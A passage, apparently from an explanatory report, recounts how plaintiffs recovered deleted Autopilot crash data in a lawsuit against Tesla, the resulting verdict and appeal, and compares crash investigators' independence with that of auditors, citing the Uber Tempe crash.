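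In 2024, the plaintiffs got the computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching it on to see what it contained. A hacker working with the plaintiffs objected because the computer might update its software and overwrite the evidence. He instead examined a copy of its memory and within minutes found the data marked for deletion, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. One of its engineers had testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the central copy on purpose.

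The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but she ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that the court should not have admitted the evidence about the data. Carrier Management (2026) reported in February that the judge had refused to overturn the verdict. The case then went to a federal appeals court, where the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla in July, according to 快科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site.

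Even after both sides had the snapshot, they disagreed about what it meant. It showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and that it planned a path straight through the parked car. A car going 62 miles per hour covers 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds. Tesla said the video made from the data proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs said it proved that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

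Re-running Autopilot on the snapshot could at best have confirmed what the car detected and planned. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Both arguments concern safeguards the design left out, and replaying the same design cannot test whether Tesla should have added them.

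### Independence and physical evidence

Crash investigators depend less on a company's records than financial auditors do. The NTSB is independent of the companies it investigates, whereas a company pays its own auditor. Investigators also have physical evidence of a kind that a refused loan does not leave. In Tempe they had the car, and they found that Uber's data agreed with data that Volvo's control modules had stored separately. The police drove the car along the same road at night to find out how far away an operator could see a pedestrian.

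Even so, the NTSB relied on Uber for most of the data and to test the new software. The plaintiffs in Florida recovered the snapshot without Tesla's copy only because the police had kept the car's computer for five years.
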